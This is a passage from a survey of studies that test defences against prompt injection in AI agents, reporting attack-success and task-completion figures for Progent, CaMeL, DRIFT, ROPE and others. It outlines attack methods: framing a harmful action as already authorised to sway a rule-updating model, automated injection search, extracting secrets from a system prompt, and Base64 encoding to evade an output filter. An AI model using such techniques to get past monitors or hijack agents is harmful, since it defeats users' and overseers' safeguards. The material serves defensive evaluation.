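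Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against undefended agents and 15.4% of the time against agents with a tool policy, so the policy stopped less than a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks on the goal, but attacks on the meaning of a figure still succeeded 9.5% of the time and attacks on the current state 12.1% of the time.

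A rule that the refund must come from the order record would prevent the harm in the example, but somebody has to write such a rule for every decision of this kind. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as an email or a note about how a dispute ended. Even the strict reading of "cannot authorise" does not rule out harm of that kind.

### The June 2026 test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe Research tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In the banking, Slack and workspace settings, they paired each of the first eight user tasks with every attacker goal. They left out the travel setting because the model got stuck in very long loops there.

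They compared three conditions: no defence with AgentDojo's standard attack, Progent with the same attack, and Progent with an attack of their own. The new attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. It was aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules, in the hope that this model would permit the call. The researchers ran everything three times, with these average results:

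| Setting | Attack success: undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Task completion: undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

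Progent cut attack success by a factor of six, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. But task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The workspace results can't show whether Progent blocks attacks, because no attack succeeded there even without it. In a run that the researchers examined, the model read the injection and answered the user's question anyway. The evidence therefore comes from banking and Slack, which have few test cases. Slack has 40, from eight user tasks and five attacker goals, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to fewer than three cases per run. The results varied little across the three runs, but all three used the same cases.

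The 2.6% may also be due more to the attack than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the harmful action sound routine weakened the instruction, so the agent was less likely to attempt it. They didn't run the new attack against an undefended agent, a fourth condition that would have tested this explanation. The attack was also a single handwritten template. It took account of how Progent works, but unlike the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study, it wasn't improved by a search that responded to failures. It also didn't try to do harm through calls that Progent already permitted; Narisetty and colleagues name such an attack as their next experiment.

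LaunchSafe has a commercial interest in the result because it builds its security tools on this kind of defence. Its researchers acknowledge the test's limits and say the results are preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

Shi and colleagues, who designed Progent, had run similar tests with GPT-4o. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Shi's team attacked the rule-updating model in several ways while automatically approving every request to widen the rules. Attack success ranged from about 0.5% to 4.2%, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary attacks. It is mildly reassuring that two teams got low figures with very different models. But both concentrated on the rule-updating model, so neither result is much evidence about the other components.

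### AgentDyn

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, which makes the benchmark easier for separation defences. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. These tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, which requires it to fetch a passcode from the user's email.

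Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gave 560 security cases. The attack was AgentDojo's standard template, so this is a static test. Its main interest is in what the defences cost:

| Defence | GPT-4o: task completion | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: task completion | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
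| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

DRIFT plans a sequence of calls from the user's request, then uses a model to judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. Some of the researchers who built AgentDyn also designed DRIFT.

CaMeL completed no tasks because it writes its whole program before it reads anything. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore no evidence of security. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes built up over a long task until it was blocking almost every useful tool.

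AgentDyn also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. A real user could approve some of the blocked calls, so the results may understate what these defences can do with user approval. The results also don't measure how many approvals users would have to give.

### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* adds an automated attacker to both benchmarks. In each of six rounds per attacker goal, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviews the best injections so far, suggests why they worked or failed and writes a new one. The model is not told which defence the agent has, and the only feedback it receives is how many of the user tasks each injection compromised. The same injection has to work for different users, as it would have to on a public web page.

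With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the results for separation defences were as follows. Task completion is without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: task completion | Static attack | Adaptive attack | AgentDyn: task completion | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
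| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

ROPE tracks the origin of each sensitive argument and blocks a call if the argument's value came from untrusted content. It did best overall on AgentDyn, but several of AgentDyn's researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. AgentDyn did not test CaMeL because doing so would have needed extensive new policies.

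The researchers also tested four other models on AgentDojo. Across all five, the adaptive attack succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against Progent, 9.0% against DRIFT and 1.8% against CaMeL. With every model, the success rate against DRIFT at least doubled under the adaptive attack, probably because DRIFT relies partly on detection, using a model to look for instructions that conflict with the user's request.

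These rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, for three reasons:

- The search had to produce a new injection and couldn't fall back on an old one that worked better. This is why some adaptive rates are below the static ones.
- To save money, the search ran against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper helper model than the versions in the final test.
- Six rounds is a small budget. Against the filter PIGuard, doubling it raised attack success from 28.0% to 30.8%.

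*AutoDojo* also sorts user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests state everything, some leave an amount or recipient to a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever a to-do list says. Filters did worst on the last kind, where PIGuard let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks, against 17.3% when the request stated everything. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE let through at most 11% in any category on the three main models, partly because Progent and DRIFT often permitted only reading when the request named no action. With another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent let through 20.8% of the attacks on to-do-list requests, though that is five attacks out of only 24.

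Progent's AgentDyn results are more worrying. In the daily-life setting, it blocked most useful calls and completed only 5% of the tasks, yet 28.5% of adaptive attacks still succeeded.

### Agents that use a shell

A coding agent may have one tool that runs any command, so rules about tool names can do little to restrict it. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a design like CaMeL to agents of this kind and tested them with five models, using 200 cases for each combination. Neither defence reduced attack success by a statistically significant amount. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, so it doesn't refute either design. But it suggests that a result from AgentDojo, where each tool has a narrow purpose, may not carry over to an agent with a shell.

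### The output-filtering study

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of a chatbot, one of which had no defence. The chatbot's system prompt contained three secrets, and an attacking model tried to extract them through conversation. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacking model sent ten prompts, then kept the best ones and rewrote them. The chatbot and the attacking model both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

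Five defences that relied on a model to resist or recognise attacks eventually leaked the secrets. Screening the input failed first, at round 39, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, until round 277. Most failed suddenly after a long period with almost no leaks, so a test of 25 rounds would have made several of them look much better.

Only the two configurations with an output filter withstood all the attacks. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any response containing pieces of the system prompt. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 that it describes would total 30,000. When the filter was removed from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none of them leaked a secret.

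This supports putting the final check outside the model, but it is weak evidence about agents because the study measured leaked secrets, not tool calls, and the attacker was the user. The scoring also favours the filter, because it counted a leak only if the response contained a secret or a run of words from the prompt, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. If the model had encoded a secret in Base64, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues work mostly at Swept AI, which sells a product for testing such defences, and the paper recommends that product.

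### What a test should report

Narisetty and colleagues' protocol asks for attack success, task completion compared with an undefended agent, how often the agent asks for approval, and the monitor's overhead. With the attacker's conditions and the results for each component added, a report on a separation defence should contain:

1. **The attacker's knowledge and budget.** The report should say whether the attacker knew the rules, what feedback each attempt gave, and how many attempts and which attacking model the tester used. It should include the same attack on an undefended agent, so that readers can tell a strong defence from a weak attack.
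2. **Attack success by component.** Labels, model-written rules, approvals, permitted calls and side channels each need their own count of attempts and failures. The report should also say how many harmful calls reached the monitor, and give a separate result for a fully compromised model.
3. **Task completion.** This needs figures with and without an attack, on tasks that require the agent to change its plan as well as on tasks that it can plan in advance.
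4. **Approval requests.** The report should give the number per task, with and without an attack, and the share of harmful requests that people approved. If the test approved or refused everything automatically, it should say so.
5. **Cost.** This includes extra model calls, tokens and delay, along with the hours that people spent writing labels and policies for the test.
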